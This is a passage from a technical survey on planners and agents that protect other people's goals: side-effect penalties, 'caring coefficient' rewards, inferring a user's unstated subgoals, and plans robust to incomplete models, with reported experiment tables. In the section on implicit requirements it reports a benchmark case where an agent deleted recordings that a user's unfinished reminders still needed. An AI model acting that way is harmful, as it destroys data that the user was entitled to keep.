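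Protecting goals is harder because the planner has to check whether each person still has a plan that works. When the robot has finished, a "clone" action saves a copy of all the facts. For each goal on the list, a "reset" action restores that copy and lets only the goal's owner act. The planner then looks for a way to reach the goal. If there is none, it marks the goal with a cross, which adds a penalty. The resets keep one person's actions from affecting whether the next person can reach their goal. A single search has to solve both the robot's task and everyone else's.

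*Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves that the lowest-cost solution to each rewritten task contains a robot plan with the lowest possible side-effect score.

### What a weight buys

The score for lost goals is the sum of their weights:

score = Σ w(g, i), over every goal g that person i could reach before and cannot reach now

The slides for *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* give two meanings for w. It can be the probability that person i will pursue goal g next. The best plan is then the one most likely to leave the next person able to do what they want. It can also be the importance of keeping an option open, even if nobody is likely to use it. If the weights add up to 1, a plan's coverage is 1 minus its score, so a full-coverage plan scores 0.

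Because the planner does not penalize the robot's own actions, it will accept a detour of any length to save one more goal, however small that goal's weight. The weights affect the choice only when the robot cannot save every goal. This is the case with the truck, since saving all three goals would take four cleanings. The planner also does not favor a short plan over a long one with the same score.

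Klassen and McIlraith give a more general formula that does include the plan's length. A plan's utility is the total weight of the goals it preserves minus the total cost of its actions. If each step costs 1, the planner takes k extra steps to preserve a goal only if the goal's weight exceeds k.

The same calculation applies to the hospital robot when the three closures belong to three people. Suppose breaking anyone's rule adds a weight of w minutes to a plan's cost. The corridor then has a total cost of 4 + w, and the outdoor route has a cost of 10, so the robot goes outdoors only if w is more than 6, the cost gap between the two routes. The weight a designer chooses for somebody's rule therefore sets the largest cost gap the robot will accept to respect it.

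### What the planner found

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the truck example and on three standard planning domains, which they adapted so that several agents could get in each other's way. The agents in these domains are aircraft that carry passengers, robots that paint floor tiles and cannot stand on wet ones, and hoists that store crates. All the weights were 1. In six of the ten distinct problems, none of the plans they checked for lost goals had any. The other four problems are below.

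| Problem | Goals on the list | Lost: ordinary plan | Lost: fewest changed facts | Lost: fewest lost goals | Planning time, ordinary (s) | Planning time, fewest lost goals (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 38.0 |
| Floor tiles A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 56.4 |
| Floor tiles C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 97.2 |
| Storage C | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 16.2 |

Changing fewer facts does not reliably protect people. In the truck problem, the number of changed facts fell from 17 to 13, but the animals still lost all three goals. In the first floor-tile problem, it fell from 6 to 2, but another robot lost a goal that the ordinary plan had left within reach.

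The ordinary plan preserved every goal in seven of the ten problems. The cost gap in those seven was zero, since the cheapest plan already covered every goal. The gap for the other three can't be calculated because the researchers reported side effects and running times but not plan lengths.

Across the ten problems, an ordinary plan took about half a second to find, while a plan with the fewest lost goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, plus up to 17 seconds to rewrite the task. The comparison is not exact, because the second kind of plan required a different planner. Adding irrelevant objects increased the time further. Tripling the number of objects in the storage problem, without changing the task, raised the total time from 17 to 102 seconds, while ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds. The researchers attribute much of this to their simple way of listing every possible action, which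 better software could improve.

Protecting people's existing plans was quicker, taking 5 to 10 seconds of planning, but it was often impossible. In two of the ten problems, the best plan disrupted as many existing plans as the ordinary plan did.

### A reward that includes other people's returns

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Their agent receives its usual reward r₁ at every step, multiplied by a coefficient α₁. When it reaches a final state s′, it also receives

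γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the total reward another person can expect from s′ onwards, P(V) is the probability that V describes that person correctly, and γ is the discount factor. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". With α₁ and γ both set to 1, as in their experiments, the agent gives up c of its own reward to give others an expected benefit of b whenever α₂b is greater than c.

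An agent that expects a penalty might never finish, because the extra term is added only at the end. Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will still finish if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting, and at least one policy is guaranteed to finish.

With a coefficient of 1, the agent prevented large losses with little effort in a simulated kitchen. It took one step to close the fridge, which kept the next cook's ingredients from spoiling, and two steps to disinfect the kitchen so that a cook with a peanut allergy could use it. The comparison agent used a method based on work by Krakovna and colleagues, which considers only the agent's own future tasks. It cleaned the kitchen just enough for an agent without allergies, so the next cook could not use it.

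The researchers then varied the coefficient α₂ in a grid world where two agents each have to make a box, one after the other. Each needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. They trained the first agent at 700 values of α₂ between 0 and 7. At 0, it left with the key, so the second agent could not make its box. Just above 0, it returned the key on its way out and lost little or no reward. At higher values, it also carried extra wood to the factory for the second agent, which reduced its reward by 12 units on top of the loss from the extra steps. According to the poster for *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, the first agent was then giving up a lot for a small benefit. Alamdari and colleagues add in the accompanying workshop paper that the two agents' average reward fell.

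The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* gives exact rewards for a variant in which both agents act at the same time and neither can bring extra materials:

| α₂ | First agent's behaviour | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | waits for the second agent to finish with the key | −33 | −25 | −58 |

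Returning the key costs the first agent 1 and saves the second agent 90, so it is worthwhile when α₂ exceeds 1/90. Waiting costs the first agent 8 and saves the second agent 8, so the first agent waits only when α₂ exceeds 1, and their combined cost stays the same.

These figures also explain why the average fell in the original experiment. At a coefficient of 1, an optimal agent maximises the sum of the two rewards, so a higher coefficient can never increase that sum. At 7, the agent will give up almost 7 units of its own reward to save the other agent from losing one unit.

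Another experiment shows how the coefficient affects coverage. An agent collects a package and has to leave the mail-room key in one of three places, and five other agents may need it next. At a coefficient of 1, the agent left the key in the nearest place, which two of the five could enter. At 5, it chose a place that four could enter, and at 25 it chose the common area, which all five could enter. Access for the fifth agent raises coverage by 0.2, which is worth one step at a coefficient of 5 and five steps at 25. The walk to the common area must therefore have been between one and five steps longer than the walk to the place chosen at 5.

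### One person's loss against other people's gains

A planner that uses a weighted sum can sacrifice one stakeholder to benefit others, as the truck example shows. With three cleanings, the truck can save both of the beaver's goals or one goal for each animal. Klassen and McIlraith's planner gives the two plans the same score because it counts goals, not animals. If it also has to preserve the animals' existing routes, it prefers the plan that saves only the beaver's goals. Different weights would break the tie. If each animal has a total weight of 1, the beaver's two goals count for 0.5 each, and the plan that helps both animals has the lower score.

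In the hospital, suppose breaking the manager's rule has a weight of 5 minutes, the technician's 3 and the family's 1. The totals are then 9 minutes for the corridor, 8 for the lift, 7 for the quiet room and 10 outdoors. The robot uses the quiet room because the family's rule has the lowest weight. Raising that weight helps only up to a point. If the faster route also saves four minutes for each of n waiting patients, the benefit is 4n patient-minutes, which exceeds any finite weight when n is large enough. A hard constraint works like an infinite weight, so the number of patients makes no difference.

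This supports using hard constraints, but they have a serious weakness when no plan satisfies everyone. A planner that had to save all three animal goals would report the task as impossible, while the weighted planner still saves two. A hard constraint also gives a mild preference the same force as a medical need. Köckemann and colleagues' household planner avoids this by combining hard rules with rules that can be broken for a penalty.

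Weights also require a common scale for different people's losses. In another of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, a neighbour, Alice, loses 20 units whenever someone walks through her garden. When Alice's coefficient is 1, the agent walks around the garden. When it is 10, the agent builds a fence at a cost of 50, and the fence also forces another neighbour, Bob, to take the longer path. Multiplying Alice's losses by ten would have the same effect as raising her coefficient from 1 to 10, so anyone whose losses are on a larger scale gets more protection. The researchers acknowledge that suitable coefficients may be hard to find. A hard constraint avoids this problem because the planner only needs to check whether a plan breaks it.

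Some methods fall between these two. In one experiment, six agents, including the learning agent, all want to play with the same doll, and the learning agent decides where to leave it. If it maximises the average return, it puts the doll near most of them. If it maximises the lowest return, it puts the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest possible walk. If it is penalised for making anyone worse off but not rewarded for making anyone better off, it leaves the doll where it was, since moving it would harm agent 6. This last rule stops gains for five agents from outweighing a loss for the sixth. It isn't a hard constraint, because a large enough saving for the learning agent itself could outweigh that loss.

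In the formula for the average return, each V can describe a different person or a different guess about the same person. Alamdari and colleagues' 2021 version also includes a rule that separates the two. It averages over the guesses about each person, then takes the lowest result among the people:

minᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) Vᵢⱼ(s′)

An unlikely guess about one person then has little influence, but averaging cannot hide a real person's expected loss. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests two further options: giving larger coefficients to whoever is worse off, and combining the views within a group by voting.

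Recent work on software agents raises the same problem, mostly without calculating plan costs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that serving one person reliably is not enough, because this ignores harm to third parties. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that weighing many stakeholders' interests can lead to paralysis without a ranking of whose preferences count. Weights provide such a ranking, but someone has to choose them. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different people or organisations, leaves more of that choice to humans. It records each conflict, its severity and each side's position, and a person can override the outcome at any stage.

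In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) study robots that help a single user without being asked. They found that earlier methods that did well with simulated users whose behaviour was fixed did much worse when the simulated user adapted to the robot, and some created more work than they saved. The other agents in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments also follow fixed policies. If a second agent learned to expect the key by the door, or wood at the factory, it might change its own behaviour, and help could then stop being worthwhile at a different coefficient.

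## A robot that does not know how its user pictures the task

The planner for the oil-spilling truck had a list of the animals' goals. A person giving a robot a job could list her own requirements in the same way, but she will probably leave out anything she thinks is bound to happen. In an example from Tulli and colleagues, a tourist asks for a plan to get to an art museum. He doesn't know that the city has a metro, so he expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. Even if he is looking forward to the walk, he has no reason to mention it, because every route he can imagine includes it. The planner's model includes the metro, so it sends him underground, and he reaches the museum without seeing the landmarks along the way.

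The household robot was unsure only about what its user would permit. In the museum example, the planner is also unsure about what the tourist believes is possible. A stakeholder model therefore has to describe his beliefs about the city as well as his wishes.

Asking the user whether he wants anything else would not help much. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a person who asks a robot for a cup of tea. She would never think to add that the tea should contain water, so if the robot asked whether she wanted anything else, she would say no. But she could easily answer if it asked whether she would mind tea made without water. The robot therefore has to work out which specific things to ask about.

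### Bottleneck states

Tulli and colleagues describe the task with two MDPs, one for the robot and one for the user. Both have the same states, actions, starting point and goal, but differ in where each action can lead. In the tourist's MDP, for example, no action takes him under the river.

A bottleneck is a state that lies on every path from the start to the goal. The user's implicit subgoals are the bottlenecks in his own model that he wants the robot to visit. The tourist expects to pass both the river and a busy junction, but he may only care about seeing the river.

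The robot doesn't know the user's exact model, so it starts with a set of possible ones. This set can be infinite, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. But whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. The method therefore replaces each action that has several possible outcomes with several actions, each with one certain outcome. Models that allow the same moves then become identical, which leaves a finite number to check.

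To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the planner attaches a large penalty to it and a small reward to the goal, then looks for the best policy. If that policy has a positive value, it reaches the goal without passing through the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. The planner repeats the test for every state in every model and pools the bottlenecks it finds. If the tourist might believe that either the old bridge or the new bridge is the only crossing, the pool includes both.

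The pool contains every subgoal the user could have under any of the models, so a policy that is certain to visit all of them on the way to the goal is a full-coverage plan. Taking the union of the models' bottleneck states leaves only the intersection of their plans, because each added state rules out the routes that miss it. The resulting plan may be one that no user would ask for. It takes the tourist over both bridges, although he expects to cross no more than one in either model.

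### Why remembering subgoals multiplies the state space

Finding a route through several subgoals is harder than finding a route to the museum, because an MDP policy chooses each action based only on the current state. If the state contains only the tourist's location, the policy must give the same directions at the museum door whether or not he has crossed the river.

The solution is to add a yes/no feature to the state for each subgoal, which records whether the robot has already visited it. Each feature doubles the number of states. If the original task has |S| states and there are n subgoals, the new task has

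|S| × 2^n

states. An 8 × 8 grid has 64 cells. With six subgoals the planner has to deal with 4,096 states, and with twenty it has to deal with about 67 million.

The new task gives a positive reward for reaching the goal with every feature set to "yes" and a negative reward for reaching it otherwise. The best policy might still miss a subgoal occasionally, for example if a crowded bridge sometimes forces a detour. The planner therefore checks whether the policy allows any path to the goal that misses a subgoal, and rejects the policy if it does, however unlikely that path is.

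### Choosing the questions

If a policy can visit every candidate, the robot follows it without asking anything. Otherwise it looks for maximal achievable subsets, which are sets of candidates that it can visit together but could not if any other candidate were added. The search includes or excludes one candidate at a time. Once the planner finds that a set is impossible, it can skip every larger set that contains it. It can also reject a set quickly if no path passes through all its members, even when every action has its most convenient outcome.

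Suppose the candidates are a bridge, a square and a park. The bridge is closed, and the tourist can visit the square or the park before the museum shuts, but not both. The maximal achievable subsets are the square alone and the park alone. The robot can ask whether the tourist wants to visit a particular place, and it stops asking once it finds a policy certain to satisfy him or proves that none exists.

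The expected cost of asking about place s is

Q(s) = C(s) + P(yes) × V(after yes) + P(no) × V(after no)

where C(s) is the cost of the question and V is the expected cost of the questions that still follow. V is zero once the robot can stop. Otherwise it is the lowest value of Q among the remaining questions. This is itself an MDP, in which the states are what the robot has learned and the actions are questions.

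In the example, the robot should ask about the bridge first. A "yes" means the task is impossible. After a "no", the robot asks about the square. If the tourist doesn't want the square, the park route covers everything he could still want. If he does, the robot also has to ask about the park. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, this order takes 1.75 questions on average. Starting with the square takes 2.25, and asking about everything takes 3.

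Tulli and colleagues prove that it is always best to ask first about the candidates that the robot cannot visit. The robot has to rule out every one of these before it can promise success, so a single "yes" means that it cannot make that promise. Because these questions always come first, the planner can leave these candidates out of the query MDP, which makes the MDP much smaller.

The result depends on the researchers' assumption of even odds. If the tourist wants the square and the park with probability 0.8 each and the bridge with probability 0.2, starting with the bridge takes 2.44 questions on average. Starting with the square and then asking about the park takes 2.16, because the tourist probably wants both, in which case the robot can stop after two questions.

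The query MDP also treats the answers as unrelated. In the two-bridge example, a tourist who says he was counting on the old bridge has revealed his model, and his answer also rules out the new bridge as the one he had in mind. The method doesn't use this information, so the robot may still ask about the new bridge.

A more serious limitation is that the method asks as few questions as possible, however much longer the route becomes. The researchers set the penalty for one question higher than any reward for a shorter route, so route length only breaks ties between strategies that need equally few questions. If the metro takes 15 minutes and a walk past every candidate takes 50, the robot chooses the walk and asks nothing, although the tourist might have been happy to save 35 minutes.

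### Questions and running times

The researchers tested the method in four simulated grid worlds: a maze, four connected rooms, a world with puddles and one with valuable and dangerous rocks. They compared it with a robot that asked about every candidate, and ran three trials for each configuration.

On 4 × 4 grids, the method asked 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, instead of 3.7 to 4.8. On 8 × 8 grids, it asked about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four worlds. In the other world, four rooms, asking about everything also took only 3.2 questions, so the method made no reduction. On 6 × 6 grids, the robot asked 13% to 40% fewer questions, but there were so few trials that the differences were at best borderline statistically significant.

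Finding the bottlenecks took 0.8 to 0.9 seconds with five user models and 1.7 to 1.8 seconds with ten, about twice as long, as one would expect when the planner tests each model separately. The layout had a larger effect, and the search took 27.4 seconds in the maze when the researchers raised the share of blocked cells from 10% to 15%.

Pruning, the step that filters out candidates the robot cannot achieve, became the bigger problem as the grids grew. On 8 × 8 grids it took 308 to 325 seconds, and a real city has far more than 64 locations. A tourist would probably rather answer a few more questions than wait five minutes for a route.

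The experiments measured how many questions and how much computing time it took to plan for full coverage, but not how much longer the robot's route became when it had to visit the candidates. They also involved no human users. Tulli and colleagues plan to run user studies, partly to test whether people would accept more questions in return for a more efficient robot.

### When the user supplies a plan

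The robot can narrow down the candidates if the user explains how she would do the job. In *Goal Alignment*, the person who wants tea tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good tea leaves from the top of the cupboard and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but if it knows what she believes about it, it can still simulate the plan in her model and list everything that would be true at the end. The list includes the good tea leaves and the robot's use of a ladder. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that everything she wants is on the list.

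If the robot can make the whole list true by some other plan, it has a full-coverage plan and doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it asks about individual facts. To judge which facts she probably wants, it looks at whether they would explain her plan. For each fact f, the probability is proportional to

exp(−β × |cost of her plan − cost of the best plan for the stated goal and f|)

Both costs come from the user's model, and a larger β means assuming that she plans more carefully. Fetching a ladder is a waste of effort if any tea will do, but makes sense if she wants the good leaves. The good leaves therefore get a high probability, but so does using the ladder, which she presumably doesn't care about, so the robot has to ask.

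The researchers tested this on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one fact from each goal and gave the robot a plan made with a faulty model. In 13 of the problems, the robot asked no questions because it could achieve everything on the list. The method saved few questions in Blocksworld, where a robot arm stacks blocks. In one problem there, the robot asked an average of 6.4 questions about 7 facts.

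In one of the 13 problems without questions, the robot's full-coverage plan ensured 69 facts beyond the stated goal in order to include the one that was missing. Many of the 69 may have been true anyway, at no extra cost. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the robot's plans, so the cost of ensuring the others is unknown.

### One reward function for two models

People can also specify a task with a reward function, which gives the robot points for each action in each state. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) show in *Expectation Alignment* that this can fail even if the user chooses the points carefully. Suppose a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing more in either. The user wants the safe outcome but believes the wrong switch leads to it.

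The proof takes three steps:

1. For the user to accept a reward function, it must lead to the safe state in her model. It must therefore give more points for pressing the switch that she believes is safe.
2. In reality, that switch leads to the unsafe state, so a robot that maximises its points ends up there.
3. A reward function that gives more points for the other switch would lead the real robot to safety, but in the user's model it leads to the unsafe state, so she would reject it.

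No reward function works in both models if the robot earns points only for pressing a switch. If it could also earn points for ending up in the safe state, one reward function would work in both, because the robot would use its own correct information to choose the switch. The example therefore supports telling a robot which outcomes to reach or avoid and letting it choose the actions.

Mechergui and Sreedharan try to recover those outcomes from the reward function. They assume that the robot knows the user's model and that the user expects it to follow an optimal policy. Under these assumptions, every policy that is optimal in her model must include the states she wants the robot to visit and none of the states she wants it to avoid, or she would have changed the rewards. The states she wants visited resemble Tulli and colleagues' bottlenecks, but they need to be on every optimal path rather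 than every possible path.

The planner finds both groups with linear programs like the household robot's, where x(s, a) is how often the robot takes action a in state s. It first computes V*, the highest total reward possible in the user's model, and then adds the constraint

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) = V*

so that only optimal policies remain. To test whether the user may want to avoid a state, the program gives a bonus for visiting it. If the robot still never goes there, the state is a candidate. To test whether she may want the robot to visit a state, the program forbids it. If no solution is left, the state is a candidate.

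Another program, which uses the robot's own model, looks for a policy that avoids all of the first group and visits all of the second. The program can break these requirements for a penalty, and the robot uses the broken ones to choose what to ask about. It repeats this after each answer until it finds a policy that meets every remaining requirement or establishes that none exists.

Real users don't always picture the optimal policy, so the researchers describe a version in which the user may have had any sufficiently good policy in mind. A state is then a candidate to avoid if any of those policies misses it, and a candidate to visit if any includes it. Full coverage becomes more demanding when the robot is less certain about how the user reasons, because it has to respect more candidates or ask more questions.

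The experiments used five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes. In one kind, the robot could use a moving walkway that the user didn't know about. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25, and the highest was for a walkway grid with 121 cells. Even the largest grids took less than four minutes on average.

The researchers compared this with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated rewards as evidence about the user's true reward function. The simplified version skipped the original method's inference step and could not ask questions. It took less than a second, but its policies broke between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average. Minimax-regret querying, the household robot's method, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes when every feature was unknown.

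The new method broke none of the user's expectations, but this is guaranteed only if the robot has the right model of the user. Tulli and colleagues relax this requirement by planning for a set of user models. Neither these results nor those from their experiments include the extra length of the robot's routes.

### Can language models infer hidden goals?

All of these methods need a formal model of the user. A language model is trained on a lot of text about what people want from tea and tourism, so it might be able to guess the unstated requirements, or at least ask the user about them.

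Language models often answer vague requests without asking for clarification. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took complete requests that people had sent to an AI assistant and removed some of the information. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question about at most 11% of the vague versions. A prompt that encouraged questions raised the rate for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 2% to 47% on the vaguest requests, but the model then also asked about 43% of the complete requests. Training worked better, with questions about 91% of the vaguest requests and 5% of the complete ones, although the simulated user always cooperated.

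An agent can sometimes discover a requirement without asking. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 tasks on a simulated phone and didn't let them question the user. The best model met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of the tasks. Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), a leaderboard for the same test, lists a later best of 53.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but has no results for models from the second half of 2026. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings, two of which are attached to unfinished reminders. Gemini 3 Flash checked the reminders and kept those two recordings, while Claude Opus 4.6 deleted them. The scores don't show how often agents fail at ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed.

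Another test, in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026), comes closer to the problem in this section. Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five domains, and made two copies of each. They removed one to five goals from the robot's copy. They added two to four false facts about the starting situation to the human's copy, which made her plan shorter but unworkable in reality. A language model received the human's plan and both copies, with the missing goals left out of both, and had to list all her goals.

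In the first experiment, the models had to answer directly, and none asked a question unprompted. In the second, the researchers told them to ask questions first. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, was given the full list of goals and answered as the human. The table gives the share of problems in which the tested model named every goal and no others. The figures for both experiments use the same wording of the main request.

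| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, with questions | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite (taking images) | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

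Questions helped both Gemma and Qwen in Blocksworld, but in the other four domains they made little difference to Gemma and made Qwen worse. Each percentage covers only the runs that finished, which numbered between 61 and 100. Blocksworld was the only domain where Mistral-Small-24B finished most of its runs, and its score there rose from 3% to 7%.

The two models did worse for different reasons. With questions, Gemma found a larger share of the hidden goals in every domain, but 33% of its answers included goals that the human didn't have, up from 17%. Qwen found fewer hidden goals in four domains, and its share of answers with unwanted goals rose from 11% to 36%. If a robot plans from a list that omits a goal, it may fail to do something the user wants. If the list includes an unwanted goal, the robot may still satisfy her but do extra work, or it may wrongly conclude that the task is impossible.

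The simulated human also makes the results hard to interpret. It sometimes listed the goals outright, so some of the improvement in Blocksworld may have come from copying the answer. At other times it gave false information, such as telling the robot that an incomplete list of goals was exhaustive. Sikes and Sreedharan used fairly small open models and plan to test commercial ones.

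## Plans that work in only some versions of an incompletely known world

The tourist's planner had an accurate model of the city and lacked information only about the tourist. Many planners also lack information about what their own actions will do. A delivery robot may have no record of whether the lift accepts its badge, or whether a receptionist will sign for a parcel. Each version of the facts that fits the robot's records is a separate model, and a plan may reach the goal in some versions and fail in others. Low coverage here means that the plan might not work, whereas in the hospital it meant that the plan might break somebody's rule.

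### Completions and robustness

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* gives the example of a robot that moves light and heavy balls between rooms. The engineer who writes its model suspects that the gripper has a fault that would let it lift only light balls. She cannot confirm this before the robot starts, so she marks "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of the pick-up action. Similarly, if the gripper may be dirty, she can mark "the ball is dirty" as a possible effect of the action.

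A model with such marks is an incomplete domain model. A completion settles each mark one way or the other, so K marks give 2^K completions, exactly one of which is true. The two marks on the pick-up action give four. Unlike a random outcome, the true completion stays the same throughout the plan. A faulty gripper fails on heavy balls every time, so trying again doesn't help.

The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it succeeds:

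R(π) = Σ Pr(D), over every completion D in which π reaches the goal

This measure weights coverage by probability. The method assumes that the uncertain details are independent, so the probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its details. A detail has a probability of 1/2 unless the engineer gives another figure.

The paper gives a small example with three facts, p₁, p₂ and p₃. Only p₂ is true at the start, and the goal is to make p₃ true. Action a₁ makes p₂ and p₃ true, but it may need p₁. Action a₂ needs p₂, and it may make p₃ true and may make p₁ false. The plan is to do a₁ and then a₂.

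| Completion | a₁ needs p₁ | a₂ makes p₃ true | a₂ makes p₁ false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | succeeds |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | succeeds |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | fails |
| 4 | yes | no | no | fails |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | succeeds |
| 6 | no | yes | no | succeeds |
| 7 | no | no | yes | succeeds |
| 8 | no | no | no | succeeds |

Neither action can make p₁ true, so if a₁ needs p₁, it has no effect and the plan depends on a₂. The plan succeeds in six of the eight completions, so its robustness is 3/4. If the engineer assigns probability 0.9 to a₁ needing p₁, the robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

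Either action alone has a robustness of 1/2, and raising that to 3/4 takes one more action. No plan can reach 1, because the robot cannot make p₃ true in completions 3 and 4.

These figures assume that an action whose preconditions are not met does nothing and the robot continues with the plan. Nguyen (2014), in *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models*, compares this "generous" rule with the standard one, under which the whole plan fails if any action cannot run. Under the standard rule, the plan fails in the first four completions, so its robustness is 1/2, no better than a₁ alone.

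Backup actions help only if the robot can recover from the first failure. A robot that finds one door locked can try another. But if it enters a room that a patient's family asked it to avoid, nothing it does later can undo that, so people's rules work more like the standard rule.

### Turning unknown actions into an unknown starting point

To find a plan with a robustness of at least ρ, the 2011 paper translates the task into conformant probabilistic planning. In that kind of problem, the planner is unsure of the starting state and the robot observes nothing along the way. The planner looks for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a chosen probability. The translation has four parts:

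1. Each uncertain detail becomes a hidden fact, such as "the gripper is faulty". It is true or false from the start, and no action changes it.
2. Each action gets one rule for every combination of its uncertain details. The pick-up action has four rules. Under one of them, the gripper is faulty and dirty, so the robot can lift the ball only if it is light, and the ball becomes dirty.
3. The starting point becomes a set of 2^K possible states, one for each completion and with the same probability.
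4. The goal stays the same, and the required probability is ρ.

The paper proves that a plan's robustness is at least ρ exactly when its translated version reaches the goal with probability at least ρ. The planner can find the most robust plan by raising ρ until no plan meets the threshold.

The researchers tested this with the planner Probabilistic-FF and a 15-minute time limit. In one task, robots from several manufacturers load heavy containers onto trucks in two cities. For each manufacturer, there is a 0.7 probability that all its robots have the same fault. In the other task, satellites take images with lenses made of several materials, any of which may be defective. The planner can make a plan more robust by adding attempts with another manufacturer's robots or a lens of another material. The table gives results for five manufacturers and three lens materials.

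| Required robustness | Containers: actions | Containers: planning time (s) | Satellites: actions | Satellites: planning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 | 48 | 246 | 10 | 0.1–0.2 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 66 | 551 | 37 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 66 | 551 | 53 | 217 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 66 | 551–552 | no plan exists | – |
| 0.9 | no plan exists | – | no plan exists | – |

In the satellite task, doubling the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.6 made the plan five times as long and multiplied the planning time by more than a thousand. No plan can succeed in every version of the world in either task, because the manufacturers or materials may all be faulty. Even with robots from all five manufacturers, the container plan's probability of success is only 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

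The planner ignored the cost of actions, so the differences in plan length are not true cost gaps, which compare the cheapest plans. For a required robustness of 0.4, it used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The 2013 version of *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* suggests that a simplification inside Probabilistic-FF likely caused this.

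More uncertainty also slowed the planner. At a required robustness of 0.1, the container task took 10.9 seconds with one manufacturer, and the time roughly doubled with each additional manufacturer, as did the number of completions. In the satellite task with five materials, the planner found no plan with a robustness of at least 0.7 within the time limit, although one with 0.7075 exists.

### Larger problems and missing details

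Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, conclude that the translation works only for small problems. For larger ones they use PISA, a planner introduced in *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* (Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2014). PISA first looks for any plan with a robustness above zero, then repeatedly looks for a more robust one until time runs out.

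Computing a plan's exact robustness is slow, so PISA guides its search with a quick lower bound. It writes the conditions for success as a list of clauses and multiplies their probabilities. Satisfying one clause never makes another less likely, so the product never exceeds the exact robustness. PISA computes the exact figure only if a quick upper bound shows that the plan could beat the current best.

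Nguyen compared PISA with an earlier planner, DeFault, in five domains. PISA's plans were at least as robust as DeFault's in 53% to 78.5% of the problems, depending on the domain. On problems based on the card game Freecell, some with 73,034 uncertain details, PISA's plans were about 8,070 times as robust on average. Robustness cannot exceed 1, so DeFault's plans must sometimes have had a robustness below 1 in 8,000, which makes the ratio a poor guide to how reliable PISA's plans were. PISA ignores plan cost, so these results don't measure the difference in cost between fully and partly robust plans.

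Nguyen and colleagues also describe an extension, CPISA, that uses records of past successful plans. Each success rules out every completion in which that plan would have failed.

The methods above all require an engineer to mark what is uncertain. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) considers a robot whose model lacks a feature that nobody has marked. The robot watches a person pack items into boxes. She opens a second box, although in the robot's model she could have stacked everything in the first. The robot assumes she packs efficiently, so it infers that its model is missing something, such as the fact that some items are fragile. It looks for the smallest changes to the model that would explain her plan, then for a plan that works in as many of the resulting models as possible. In simulations, the robot's plans succeeded more often at little extra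 cost. However, if the person opened the second box out of habit, the robot would learn a rule that doesn't exist.

### Rules can make the search smaller

The computation needed for planning depends on how the models differ as well as how many there are. If the models agree on what actions do and differ only in which states they forbid, the planner can remove every state that any model forbids and solve an ordinary planning problem with the rest. The household robot's linear program does this with locked and unknown features. Even with ten people's rules, the planner tracks only one state at a time and has fewer states to search than it would with no rules.

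Planning may therefore become easier, but not always. Planners usually estimate the distance to the goal, and if a rule blocks the direct route, they may explore many dead ends before finding a detour. To show that no permitted plan exists, the planner has to rule out every state the robot can reach. Requiring the robot to visit something, as the tourist's subgoals do, also enlarges the search.

### A short list of models with different dynamics

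When the models disagree about what actions do, the same sequence of actions can lead to a different state in each one. The planner then has to follow all of these states at once. If there are |S| states and k models, there are up to

|S|^k

combinations. A building with 1,000 states and three models has up to a billion.

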